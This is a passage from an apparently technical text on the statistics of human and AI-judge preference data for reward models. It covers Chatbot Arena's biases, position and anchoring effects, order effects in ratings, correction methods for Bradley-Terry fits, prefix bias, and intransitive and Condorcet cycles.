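If a user compares two responses to the same prompt, all of these influences apply to both. A user who is about to end the conversation will do so regardless of which response they prefer, so neither gets extra credit for coming at the end. If the user still picks the one that says "bye", they presumably liked it more. Comparing can't remove a real preference for warmth or flattery, but it does stop the reward model from scoring a response higher because the user happened to be feeling generous.

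A developer who has only thumbs up and thumbs down might try to get the same benefit by pairing a response that one user liked with a response that another user disliked. These pairs have the same format as preference data, so a Bradley-Terry model can be fitted to them, but no user compared the two responses. As in the earlier example of a harsh person and a lenient person who each judged one essay, differences in leniency still affect the data, and collecting more pairs doesn't remove that effect.

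In a simple model from *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025), each item has a quality between 0 and 1, and a user rates it positively only if its quality is above their personal threshold. Suppose response A has quality 0.7 and goes to demanding users, with thresholds between 0.5 and 1, while response B has quality 0.6 and goes to easy-going users, with thresholds between 0 and 0.5. B always gets a positive rating and A often doesn't, so B wins in every pair where only one response is rated positively, even though it is the worse response.

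Pairing ratings from different prompts adds bias. If people give more thumbs up for jokes than for legal advice, a reward model trained on these pairs will mostly learn to score jokes higher. Pairing two ratings from the same user removes that user's constant leniency, but not this difference between prompts.

### Chatbot Arena

The best-known collection of such choices is Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, a public website that began as a university research project in 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed language models side by side, and votes for one, calls it a tie or says that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It has gathered millions of votes, which probably makes it the largest public experiment in which the same user judges both responses. The operators use a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a leaderboard.

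This design avoids most of the problems with hearts and thumbs because both models answer the same prompt from the same person. Users can also vote that both responses are bad, which records some of the absolute judgement that comparisons usually lose. However, the standard ranking method counts that vote as a tie, the same as a tie between two excellent responses.

The results still depend on who votes and what they ask. Suppose model X beats model Y in 70% of votes on programming and 40% of votes on creative writing. If 60% of the votes are about programming and the rest are about creative writing, X wins 58% overall and ranks higher. If only 20% are about programming, X wins 46% and ranks lower, even though the voters' leniency and the models' abilities are the same. The visitors are volunteers, and some vote far more than others, so their mix of interests may not match that of people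 who use chatbots at work or school.

Visitors can also leave without voting. If they mostly vote when one response is clearly better, the leaderboard will exaggerate the distances between models, though it may still rank them correctly. The ranking could be wrong if the decision to vote is related to which model the visitor prefers, for instance because people who like short answers tend to lose patience and leave.

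The choice of which models to show also affects the scores, because tastes differ and the visitors change over time. A model that left the site in its first year has votes only from early visitors. The leaderboard connects it to recent models through others that stayed longer, as though early and late visitors wanted the same things. If everyone had the same tastes and the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, showing some models more often would only make their scores more precise.

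Developers can also test unreleased models on the site, which lets luck affect the ranking. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each version's score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. If the company releases that version and publicises its test score, it gets credit for an improvement that doesn't exist. This can happen even if every vote is a fair comparison by one person, because the error comes from choosing the best score afterwards. New votes on the released version would bring its score back down.

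## Position effects and anchoring on the first response

When one user judges both responses, the user's leniency cancels, but one response still has to come first. If visitors to Chatbot Arena favour the response on the left, or whichever one they read last, that response gains an advantage unrelated to its quality. This is a *position effect*, a constant advantage for whichever item occupies a given place.

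To add it to the algebra, let δ be the extra credit that a person gives to the first item. With s and t as the qualities of A and B, and u and v as the noise, the difference between the two impressions when A comes first is

(s − t) + δ + (u − v)

The order term, δ, stays because, unlike leniency, it raises only one of the two impressions. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the first item wins becomes

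P(first beats second) = σ(s − t + δ)

A positive δ favours the first item and a negative δ favours the second. With a δ of 2, a person picks the first of two equally good responses 88% of the time. An examiner's preference for their own board's scripts also remains after subtraction when it applies to only one of the two scripts. If the scripts swap places, that preference still favours the same script, but δ now favours the other one.

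Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, found in the nineteenth century that when he lifted two weights one after the other, the order affected which felt heavier. Psychologists call this the time-order error. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to include order effects within a pair. When the model is written in terms of worths, an order effect of δ = 2 multiplies the first item's worth by about 7.4. Statisticians use a similar term to model home advantage in sport.

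### How much position matters to people

HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA's dataset of ratings and preferences for the same responses, gives a rough idea of the size of the position effect. Wang and colleagues report that the second response won in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the rest were ties. The second response therefore won 53% of the pairs that had a winner, which corresponds to a δ of about −0.13. With more than 7,000 such pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the difference came from slight preferences, as the second response was rated slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%.

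This may not be a position effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, or that the response annotators read last made a stronger impression. The helpfulness ratings also favor the second response, which scored higher in 39.3% of pairs, while the first scored higher in 33.9%. Both explanations fit these ratings, because annotators had both responses in front of them when they rated, so reading a response last could have raised its rating too.

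Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found a larger lean in the opposite direction. Their annotators compared responses in seven languages and chose response A in 58–64% of non-tied judgements on every criterion except safety. But every pair came from the same small group of model families, so A would also win more often if the stronger families tended to be listed first.

In a third dataset, the response people preferred was listed second almost exactly half the time, but this doesn't show whether position influenced their choices. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, built the dataset from existing comparisons and randomly assigned the order of the responses after people had already chosen.

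A clean estimate of the position effect requires randomising the order of the responses before people read them, then counting how often people choose the one shown first. Direct measurements seem scarce for people reading two AI responses, although any company that randomises the order and records it could make one.

Even an equal split between the two positions wouldn't prove that position is harmless, because opposite biases can cancel out. Suppose half the raters have a δ of 2 and the other half a δ of −2. When two responses are equally good, each rater picks the one in their favoured position 88% of the time, but each position still wins half the comparisons across the panel.

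### Judge models

The effect is easier to measure in judge models, because researchers can ask about the same pair in both orders without the model remembering its first answer. Mikhailov and colleagues did this with 12 judges, which could also declare a tie. These are some of the results:

| Judge model | Chose the first response in both orders | Chose the second response in both orders | Same verdict in both orders |
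|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

The weaker models mostly favoured the first response, while GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. A judge that favours neither position overall can still be inconsistent. Qwen3-32B favoured each position about equally often, but almost a third of its verdicts changed with the order. In most of those cases, it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

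Wedgwood and colleagues had three newer models compare responses without the option to call a tie. They used 27,734 pairs in random order and excluded prompts with an objectively correct answer. Gemini 3 Flash chose the second response 52.1% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 had shown almost no preference for either position in Mikhailov and colleagues' test, perhaps because it could call close pairs a tie, though the two tests also used different prompts.

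Position should matter most when two responses are close in quality. With a δ of 2, a judge would pick the same response in both orders 21% of the time if the two were equally good, but 88% if one were better by 4. *Judging the Judges*, a 2025 study of position bias with the same title as the essay-scoring paper mentioned earlier, found this pattern among 15 older judges.

However, the study's way of measuring quality would have produced some of this pattern by itself. It used win rates that counted an inconsistent pair as half a win for each side, so two models with many inconsistent judgements between them would look close in quality even if they weren't.

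In the same study, the most capable judges gave the same answer to a repeated question at least 95% of the time, so these effects aren't random. They also depend on the task. Claude 3 Haiku picked the same response in both orders 57% of the time on one benchmark and 23% on another.

Even a separate δ for each judge and task may be too simple. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three older models choose between two options of similar quality, either job candidates' CVs or paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The order term here depended on the overall level of quality, which subtraction is supposed to remove.

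Position can override a judge's preference, which is more harmful than deciding cases where the judge has none. Yin and colleagues tested for this by changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of 0, the models picked the same position in at least 98% of colour comparisons, whichever colour was there. At a temperature of 1, one colour won significantly more often across both orders in 8 of 12 tests. The models therefore had a preference in those 8 tests, but the order had overridden it at a temperature of 0.

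Noise in a judge's choices makes it possible to detect a quality gap smaller than δ. Without noise, a judge with a δ of 0.2 always picks the first option when the gap is 0.1, so the two orders cancel and the result looks like a tie. With some noise, the better option wins slightly more often overall, and enough repetitions will reveal the gap.

### Order effects in ratings

Rating one response at a time removes the order of responses, but other parts of the task, such as the list of possible scores, still have an order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models a single response and a list describing what each score from 1 to 5 meant. They rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by the order would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the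 last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

When the judges scored several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.8 points out of 5.

This kind of order effect should distort a ranking less than a position effect in a comparison does, as long as every response is rated using the same list of scores in the same order. If a judge favours the last score on the list and that score is 5, most responses will score higher. As with leniency, subtracting one response's score from another's removes much of this shift.

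Xu and colleagues nevertheless found that the order could change which response came top. They scored four responses to each prompt, first with one fixed list and then by averaging over ten orders of the list, and the winner changed for 15–41% of prompts. Some of these changes probably come from ties, because a fixed list gives mostly whole-number scores and averaging separates responses that had the same score. This would explain why the winner changed for 21–38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had very little position effect.

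### What each remedy recovers

The usual remedy for a position effect in comparisons is to balance the order, either by showing each response first half the time or by having a judge see both orders and averaging the results. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 and the order effect δ is 2. A wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. Without the order effect, it would win 62% of the time.

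Balancing has removed the average advantage of appearing first, so two equally good responses would each win half the time. But it has also made the difference between A and B look smaller, because a 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of only 0.21.

Another option is to collect both orders and discard every pair in which the winner changed. If the two answers are independent, A wins both times in 16.9% of cases and B in 6.2%. Writing g for the true gap, the odds in A's favour among these cases are

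e^(g + δ) × e^(g − δ) = e^(2g)

The order term cancels, and the fitted gap is exactly twice the true gap, so halving it corrects the estimate. However, the method discards 77% of the pairs. It also assumes the two answers are independent, which is false if a person remembers the first answer or a model answers with almost no randomness.

Counting inconsistent pairs as ties keeps all the data, but it amounts to averaging the two orders, because each response gets half a win from every such pair.

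The last option is to fit δ as part of the model. A's win rates of 92% and 18% correspond to log-odds of 2.5 and −1.5. Half their sum, 0.5, is the true gap, and half their difference, 2, is the order term.

| Method | A's results | Fitted gap (true gap 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Always show A first | Wins 92% | 2.50 |
| Balance the order, or average both orders | Wins 55% | 0.21 |
| Count inconsistent pairs as ties | Wins 55%, counting a tie as half | 0.21 |
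| Discard inconsistent pairs | Wins 73% of the remaining 23% | 1.00 |
| Fit δ | Wins 92% when first and 18% when second | 0.50 |

Fitting δ doesn't require every pair to appear in both orders, but the order must vary enough that no response always appears in the same position. The analyst also needs a record of the order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSCAR* that relabelling the data so that the preferred response always comes first erases that record. Preference datasets that store only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response have the same problem.

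If a judge gives a graded score for each pair instead of a choice, the analyst can subtract δ directly. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested a small network that uses a language model's internal states to score which of two replies a person preferred, with a positive score favouring the first. The network had mostly learned to pick whichever reply came first, so it was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply always came first, but only 19.2% of the time when it always came second.

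When a pair is scored in both orders, one score is the content term plus an order bonus, and the other is minus the content term plus the same bonus. Subtracting the second score from the first and halving the result cancels the bonus and leaves only the content term. Scored this way, the network was right 64.7% of the time. If each pair had been shown once in a random order, it would have been right about 57% of the time, because every score would still have included the bonus.

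### When the shrinkage matters

If balancing shrank every gap by the same proportion, the ranking wouldn't change. But the shrinkage depends on the judge. Let D be how much more often a judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second. Liu and colleagues show that, for small gaps, averaging over both orders multiplies the measured gap by about

1 − D²

When δ is 2, D is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 and the multiplier is 0.42, which is why a gap of 0.5 shrank to 0.21.

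A judge with a strong position effect therefore looks indecisive even if it can tell good responses from bad ones. Like real differences in decisiveness, this can lead to an incorrect ranking when different judges handle different pairs. Suppose responses A, B and C have qualities 1.5, 0 and 1. A judge with a δ of 2 compares A with B, with each shown first half the time, and A wins 67% of the time. A judge with no position effect compares C with B, and C wins 73% of the time. A standard Bradley-Terry model would rank C above A, although A is better.

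Liu and colleagues checked the formula on 18 judge models. They estimated each judge's decisiveness with and without an order term, using different prompts from those used to measure the order effects. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the ratio of the two estimates closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. Averaging both orders left the median judge with 93% of its corrected decisiveness, but left Llama-4-Scout with 54%.

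Adding an order term also reduced the error in predicting judges' choices on new prompts by 14–23% across four datasets. On one of them, the term moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, matching the ranking from human votes. But this was a single swap among six models, and predictions of individual human votes improved only slightly, so the evidence that the term describes judges accurately is stronger than the evidence that it improves rankings.

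Balancing the order may be enough for human raters. If everyone had a δ of −0.13, as the HelpSteer2-Preference figures would imply, averaging both orders would shrink small gaps by less than half a percent. The shrinkage would be larger if individuals had strong position biases in opposite directions that cancelled out in the total.

### Anchoring on the first response

A position effect is the same whatever the first response contains, whereas in *anchoring on the first response*, the content of the first response changes how a person judges the second. If response A to a medical question mentions a side effect and response B doesn't, someone who reads A first will notice the omission in B, while someone who starts with B may finish it without thinking about side effects. Anchoring can also mislead a reader into taking a correct figure in the second response for a mistake because the first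 confidently gave a wrong one.

A single δ can't describe a position effect that changes direction from pair to pair. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second, while C beats D 60% of the time when C comes first and 80% when it comes second. The order changes both results by 20 points, but in opposite directions, so a model with one δ for both pairs would estimate it as zero.

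Collecting judgements in both orders puts each response in each position, but averaging them doesn't necessarily give the preference people would have without anchoring. In the medical example, readers who start with A know what to look for in B. Averaging mixes their judgements with those of readers who start with B and are less informed, and the data don't show which group the developer should trust.

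The best-known experiments on this come from research on consumer choice. Houston, Sherman and Baker (1989) described two options to people one after the other, each as a list of features, some shared by both options and others unique to one. People tended to choose the second option when the unique features were good and the shared ones bad, and the first option when the reverse was true.

This happens because people start from the option in front of them and check it against what they remember of the earlier one. For example, two flats might be on the same noisy street, the first with a balcony and the second with a large kitchen. Someone reading about the second flat discounts the shared noise and notices the kitchen, which the first flat couldn't match. The balcony gets less attention, so the second flat looks better. If the first flat instead has damp and the second has a broken lift,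 the same process makes the second flat look worse.

Bruine de Bruin and Keren (2003) found that the direction of comparison also matters when people judge options in a sequence. People judged later options more favorably when their unique features were good and less favorably when those features were bad.

The position advantage in these experiments depends on the kind of pair, but it stays with the same position when the two options are swapped. Averaging both orders of each pair should therefore cancel it, while a single δ for all pairs would miss how it varies between kinds of pair. This effect could matter for AI responses, because two answers to the same prompt often share most of their content.

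Yin and colleagues found what looks like a similar bias in judge models. Strong candidates may share their strengths and differ in their flaws, which would favour the first one shown, while weak candidates may share their flaws and differ in their strengths, which would favour the second. But a paint colour isn't a list of features, and Yin and colleagues regard the pattern as peculiar to language models, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

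### Drift in a sequence of ratings

People who rate items one at a time can anchor on all the earlier ones. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) showed online workers ten circles in sequence and asked them to place each one in the size order of the whole set, from 1 for the smallest tenth to 10 for the largest. Two groups saw the same five large circles last. Those large circles received an average rating of 8.99 from workers who had first seen five small circles, and 6.78 from workers who had already seen the same large circles in the first half.

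Correct answers would also have produced much of that gap. In the first group, the large circles were the top half of the set, so the correct answers averaged 8. In the second group, every circle was large, so the correct average was about 5.5. Better evidence of bias comes from within the second group, which rated the large circles 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second, although the correct answers hadn't changed.

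In another experiment, 50 workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and finally the second smallest. Only 10 scored the last circle above the first, although the last was larger. When Wang and Pananjady then asked directly which of the two was larger, 25 answered correctly. A second group saw the same circles with the first and last exchanged, so that the last was now the smaller, and 47 of 50 answered correctly. The large circles in between apparently made the last one seem small even in a direct comparison, at least when people had to remember the first.

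Wang and Pananjady explain the mistaken scores with a simple model. If an item ranks r-th from the bottom among the t items so far, its score is

r / (t + 1)

The first circle scores 1/2 whatever its size, because there is nothing to compare it with. The last circle is the second smallest of the five and scores 2/6, or 1/3, so it ranks below a smaller circle. An analyst who knows the order can correct this by multiplying 1/3 by 6, which gives 2, the circle's rank from the bottom among the five.

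In this model, two neighbouring items are always ranked in the right order, and the mistakes arise between items that are further apart. This favours comparing two responses that a person has just read over comparing scores from different points in a session. But the model assumes that people remember how every earlier item ranked, and scores in real sequences are less regular. Wang and Pananjady cite research in which skaters' percentile rank rose by 2% on average for each place later they performed. Other studies of sports and talent contests find that judges sometimes move a performer's score closer to the previous performer's and sometimes further from it.

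### Prefix bias

Readers may also anchor on the opening of a response. Lambert lists prefix bias among the common problems in preference data. With this bias, the beginning of a response has too much influence on which response people prefer. Swapping the order of the two responses doesn't remove it, because each response keeps its opening.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, use the term more narrowly. They trained reward models on comments from a legal advice forum, using upvotes as a substitute for direct preferences, then added short phrases to the start of the comments. When two comments were otherwise identical, one reward model preferred the version starting with "I am a woman" to the one starting with "I am a man" about 90% of the time. When the comments differed, adding "I am a woman" to only the worse one lowered the model's accuracy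 from about 79% to about 61%.

The same reward model also preferred each phrase to no phrase, so it may have been reacting partly to unusual text rather than to gender. Kumar and colleagues chose the phrases as a diagnostic test and don't suggest that people normally write this way. The result shows that a few opening words can sway a reward model, but it doesn't measure how much the opening sways a person comparing two responses.

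### Separating anchoring from position

Little direct evidence exists on anchoring in people who compare AI responses, but an experiment could measure it separately from position. Researchers could take two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and write a second version of A that adds one feature, such as a warning about a side effect. They would randomly assign each rater one version of A and one presentation order, and have each rater judge the pair only once, because a second judgment might repeat the first.

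Let g be the gap between the plain version of A and B, f the appeal of the warning itself, and a the extra effect of having read the warning before B. The table gives the log-odds that A wins, with an example in which g is 0, δ is −0.13, f is 0.3 and a is 0.4:

| | A comes first | A comes second |
|---|---|---|
| A without the warning | g + δ = −0.13 (A wins 47%) | g − δ = 0.13 (A wins 53%) |
| A with the warning | g + δ + f + a = 0.57 (A wins 64%) | g − δ + f = 0.43 (A wins 61%) |

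Adding the warning raises the log-odds by 0.7 when A comes first and by 0.3 when A comes second. The position effect δ is the same with and without the warning, so it cancels out of both increases. Without anchoring, the two increases would be equal, so their difference of 0.4 is the anchoring effect.

The experiment would need about 3,200 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting an anchoring effect of 0.4. Those choices should cover many prompts and different kinds of added feature, since anchoring may work in opposite directions in different cases. Averaging δ over the pairs without an added feature would also give a randomised estimate of the position effect in people.

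The experimenter would also have to separate screen position from reading order. Most English readers start on the left, so a preference for the left side looks the same as a preference for whichever response they read first. Revealing the responses one at a time, starting on the left for half the raters and on the right for the others, would separate the two.

Raters could also score B on its own scale after choosing. If the warning in A lowers B's score more when A comes first, reading A has changed raters' impression of B. If the warning affects only the choice, raters are probably weighing the same impressions differently when they compare.

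## Intransitivity

A person who scores three essays once each can't contradict themselves about the order. If A gets more points than B, and B gets more than C, then A has more points than C. But when the same person compares the essays in pairs, they can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Psychologists call this pattern *intransitivity*, and no set of scores can reproduce it. A strong position effect is enough to cause it, because a judge who always picks the first option will produce this pattern if the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A.

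Ratings may therefore seem more consistent than comparisons even when the impressions behind them are equally noisy. Suppose essays A, B and C have qualities 2, 1 and 0, and the noise in each impression has the Gumbel distribution that yields the Bradley-Terry formula. A person who rates the essays forms one impression of each, while a person who compares them forms new impressions for every pair.

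| | One rating per essay | Comparison of all three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 49% | 47% |
| Wrong order | 51% | 40% |
| Cycle | 0% | 13% |

The two methods recover the correct order about equally often. The ratings never form a cycle because misjudging an essay only moves it up or down the ranking. With comparisons, some of the same unreliability appears as a cycle, which at least shows that the judgements are noisy. Ties on a coarse rating scale can hide even more of this unreliability.

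Ratings could still prevent one kind of inconsistency. Someone might prefer essay A to B for its arguments, B to C for its style, and C to A for its length. Giving each essay a single score forces this person to weigh the three qualities against each other. A researcher could test whether this weighing prevents cycles by having people score the essays in pairs. If they give A a 7 and B a 6, then B a 7 and C a 6, then C a 7 and A a 6, the scores form a cycle too, which ordinary ratings avoid only because they record one number per essay.

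### Circular triads

A *circular triad* is a set of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. When a person has compared every pair among n items, a formula by Kendall and Smith gives the number of circular triads, d, from each item's number of wins, a:

d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½Σa²

With three items, the first term is 2.5. If the person prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the items have 2, 1 and 0 wins. The squares add up to 5, so d is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0. If the person prefers C to A instead, each item has one win, the squares add up to 3, and d is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.

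The formula works because every triad without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with *a* wins beats both other items in *a*(*a* − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of items it beat. Adding these up over all items gives the number of consistent triads, and the rest are circular.

The three pairwise choices among three items have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so someone who tosses a coin for each choice makes about a quarter of triads circular. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest possible number of them. For 30 items, at most 1,120 of the 4,060 triads can be circular, or 28%. Random choice is therefore almost as inconsistent as possible, with a coefficient of about 0.09.

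A person with ordinary preferences can produce cycles. The person in the first table follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and still produces a cycle 13% of the time. But under that model, a cycle is equally likely to run A-B-C-A or A-C-B-A, because the odds around the loop multiply to 1. If most cycles run in the same direction, and position effects aren't the cause, the Bradley-Terry model is wrong about those items.

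A low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is good, either. A judge who always prefers the longer essay never produces a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues had three small language models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should get help first. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen had the most on three of them, but its rankings changed least from one run to the next.

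They also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they added cases, whereas it falls quickly in a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced items. This isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry, because they made the smaller sets by sampling from the larger ones, and a triad from a random subset is as likely to be circular as one from the whole set, whatever model the judge follows.

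### Do individuals have cyclic preferences?

The best-known evidence for cycles in one person's preferences is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Participants compared five gambles in pairs, each gamble having a larger prize and a smaller chance of winning than the one before. Someone might choose the larger prize when the chances are nearly equal, but the better chance when the difference is too large to ignore. They would then prefer each gamble to the one before it, but also prefer the first to the last.

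Tversky selected eight people from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to such cycles, and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time. Some of the eight had preferences that formed cycles.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reply that a person can produce this result without ever having a cyclic preference. In their example, an adviser always picks the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building on each of three days. The adviser therefore ranks the places ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Over a term, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

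To tell shifting rankings from real cycles, they use the *triangle inequality*. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However a person's rankings vary, it follows that

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

The adviser's total is exactly 2, the most that a mixture of rankings can produce. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30% has a total of 2.1. No mixture of rankings can produce that, even though this person's majority choices are transitive.

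Six of Tversky's eight participants violated the inequality somewhere, but only one did so by clearly more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 people they hadn't screened and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the inequality significantly, both from the same person. In simulations, their test detected about 77% of randomly chosen violations, so it would probably have caught large ones if they were common.

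This defends the idea that people have a consistent ranking at any given moment. But it is less useful to someone who wants a scale, because no single set of quality values can describe the adviser's choices.

Another way to separate real cycles from mistakes is to ask the same questions twice. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, quote a conclusion by Birnbaum and Diecidue from 2015 that very few people repeat the same intransitive pattern. They suspected that earlier researchers had used the wrong lotteries, and designed new ones. In the most successful set, each lottery has three equally likely prizes:

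| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

In the first round, 59 of 100 students preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, which forms a cycle. None cycled in the opposite direction. Across ten sets of lotteries, the cycle rate over two rounds ranged from 18% to 59%. In three of the ten sets, a cycle was the most common of the eight possible patterns of preference.

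Shifting rankings can't explain the result for this set. Someone who draws a new ranking for every choice will produce a cycle at most a third of the time. The first-round choices also break the triangle inequality, with a total of 2.37. The second-round total of 1.81 is within the limit, although 60 students still produced cycles. Eighteen of those cycles ran in the opposite direction, and opposite cycles partly cancel in the total. This illustrates one of Butler and Pogrebna's objections, that people with cyclic preferences can satisfy the inequality.

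The evidence that individuals repeat their cycles is mixed. On the set above, 34 students cycled in both rounds, and we would expect 35 if the two rounds were independent. On the other nine sets there were 99 such repeats, about twice the 47 expected by chance. So some people seem to have a stable tendency to cycle on some lotteries. But Butler and Pogrebna designed these lotteries to produce cycles, and found a rate of only 6% on a control set, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often people cycle when they judge essays or chatbot responses.

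### Majority cycles

A group can produce a cycle even if every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three raters score three essays as follows:

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in 1785. The cycle comes from differences in taste rather than leniency, so comparing can't remove it. Averaging the scores hides the cycle by turning it into a three-way tie.

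In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can match the majority's preference on every pair of responses to a prompt if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that with three or more labellers, the chance of avoiding such a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

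If three labellers each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle in the majority preference, a chance of 5.6%. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triads, each with the same chance, so at least one triad is cyclic about 44% of the time. With 300 responses and 100 triads, the figure is 99.7%.

The theorem assumes that every labeller has a strict ranking without cycles and that the labellers' rankings are independent. The rankings can be completely random, or they can follow the Luce model, in which each response has a weight. The labeller fills the ranking from the top, choosing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within limits that don't depend on the number of responses.

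These assumptions weaken the result as an objection to reward models. In a very large population that follows the Luce model, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact share of people who prefer one response to another, so there are no majority cycles and a reward model could describe the population perfectly. The cycles appear because, in the theorem, a limited panel of labellers is the whole population. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles would disappear as the panel grew. If the rankings are completely random, a large population splits evenly on every pair, so there is no majority to represent.

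A cycle persists in a large population only if tastes are distributed in certain ways, such as in three equal groups that agree with Raters 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Liu and colleagues cite Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) as evidence that cyclic majorities occur in real data. How common they are among chatbot users can't be derived from the theorem and has to be measured.

### Cycles in judge models

To find cycles in one person's preferences, researchers need that person's choices on all three pairs from a set of three items. Many preference datasets can't be used for this. HelpSteer2-Preference has only two responses per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues' raters ranked more responses at a time, but comparisons derived from a ranking can't contain a cycle.

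Judge models are easier to test because they can judge every pair separately. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three of them compare answers to questions that need several sentences of explanation. The models' choices formed cycles in 4.7% of the triads tested for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 25% expected from random choice. Jahan and colleagues treat a triad as untestable if the same answer wins the first two comparisons, because the triad can't then form a cycle. Leaving out such triads raises the rate for any judge, including a random one. Position effects may account for some of the cycles. In the same study, swapping the order of the answers barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered that of the other two models by about two percentage points.

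Tripathi and colleagues ran a similar test on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot responses, and varied the order of the responses to limit position effects. They found intransitive choices in 10.8% of cases for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0% when the models judged only how well a response followed instructions. They counted a case as intransitive whenever a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, so some cases may involve a tie between A and C rather than a full cycle.

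Pokharel and colleagues note that earlier research found more cycles among items of similar quality, which is what noise alone would produce. A judge's cycle rate therefore depends heavily on how close the responses are in quality, and it would be a mistake to rank judges by rates from different datasets. Repeating the comparisons, as Butler and Pogrebna did with people, would help show how many of the cycles are stable.

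### Similar models in Chatbot Arena

Votes can also violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Given how Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B did against the same opponents, the 70B model should have won 60.3% of the votes that picked a winner between them. It won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes.

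Overall, in votes between versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicts, so a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for different generations from the same lab. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, but with much more uncertainty.

Cancellation is a likely explanation. If two responses share a style, a visitor's momentary reaction to that style affects both impressions equally and cancels, as leniency does. Less noise is left, so the better response wins more often. Differences in taste can cancel too, because a dislike of bullet points doesn't matter when both responses use them. Bakshi and colleagues can't separate these explanations with Arena's data, but they found that similar wording and formatting predicted the effect better than similar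 meaning.

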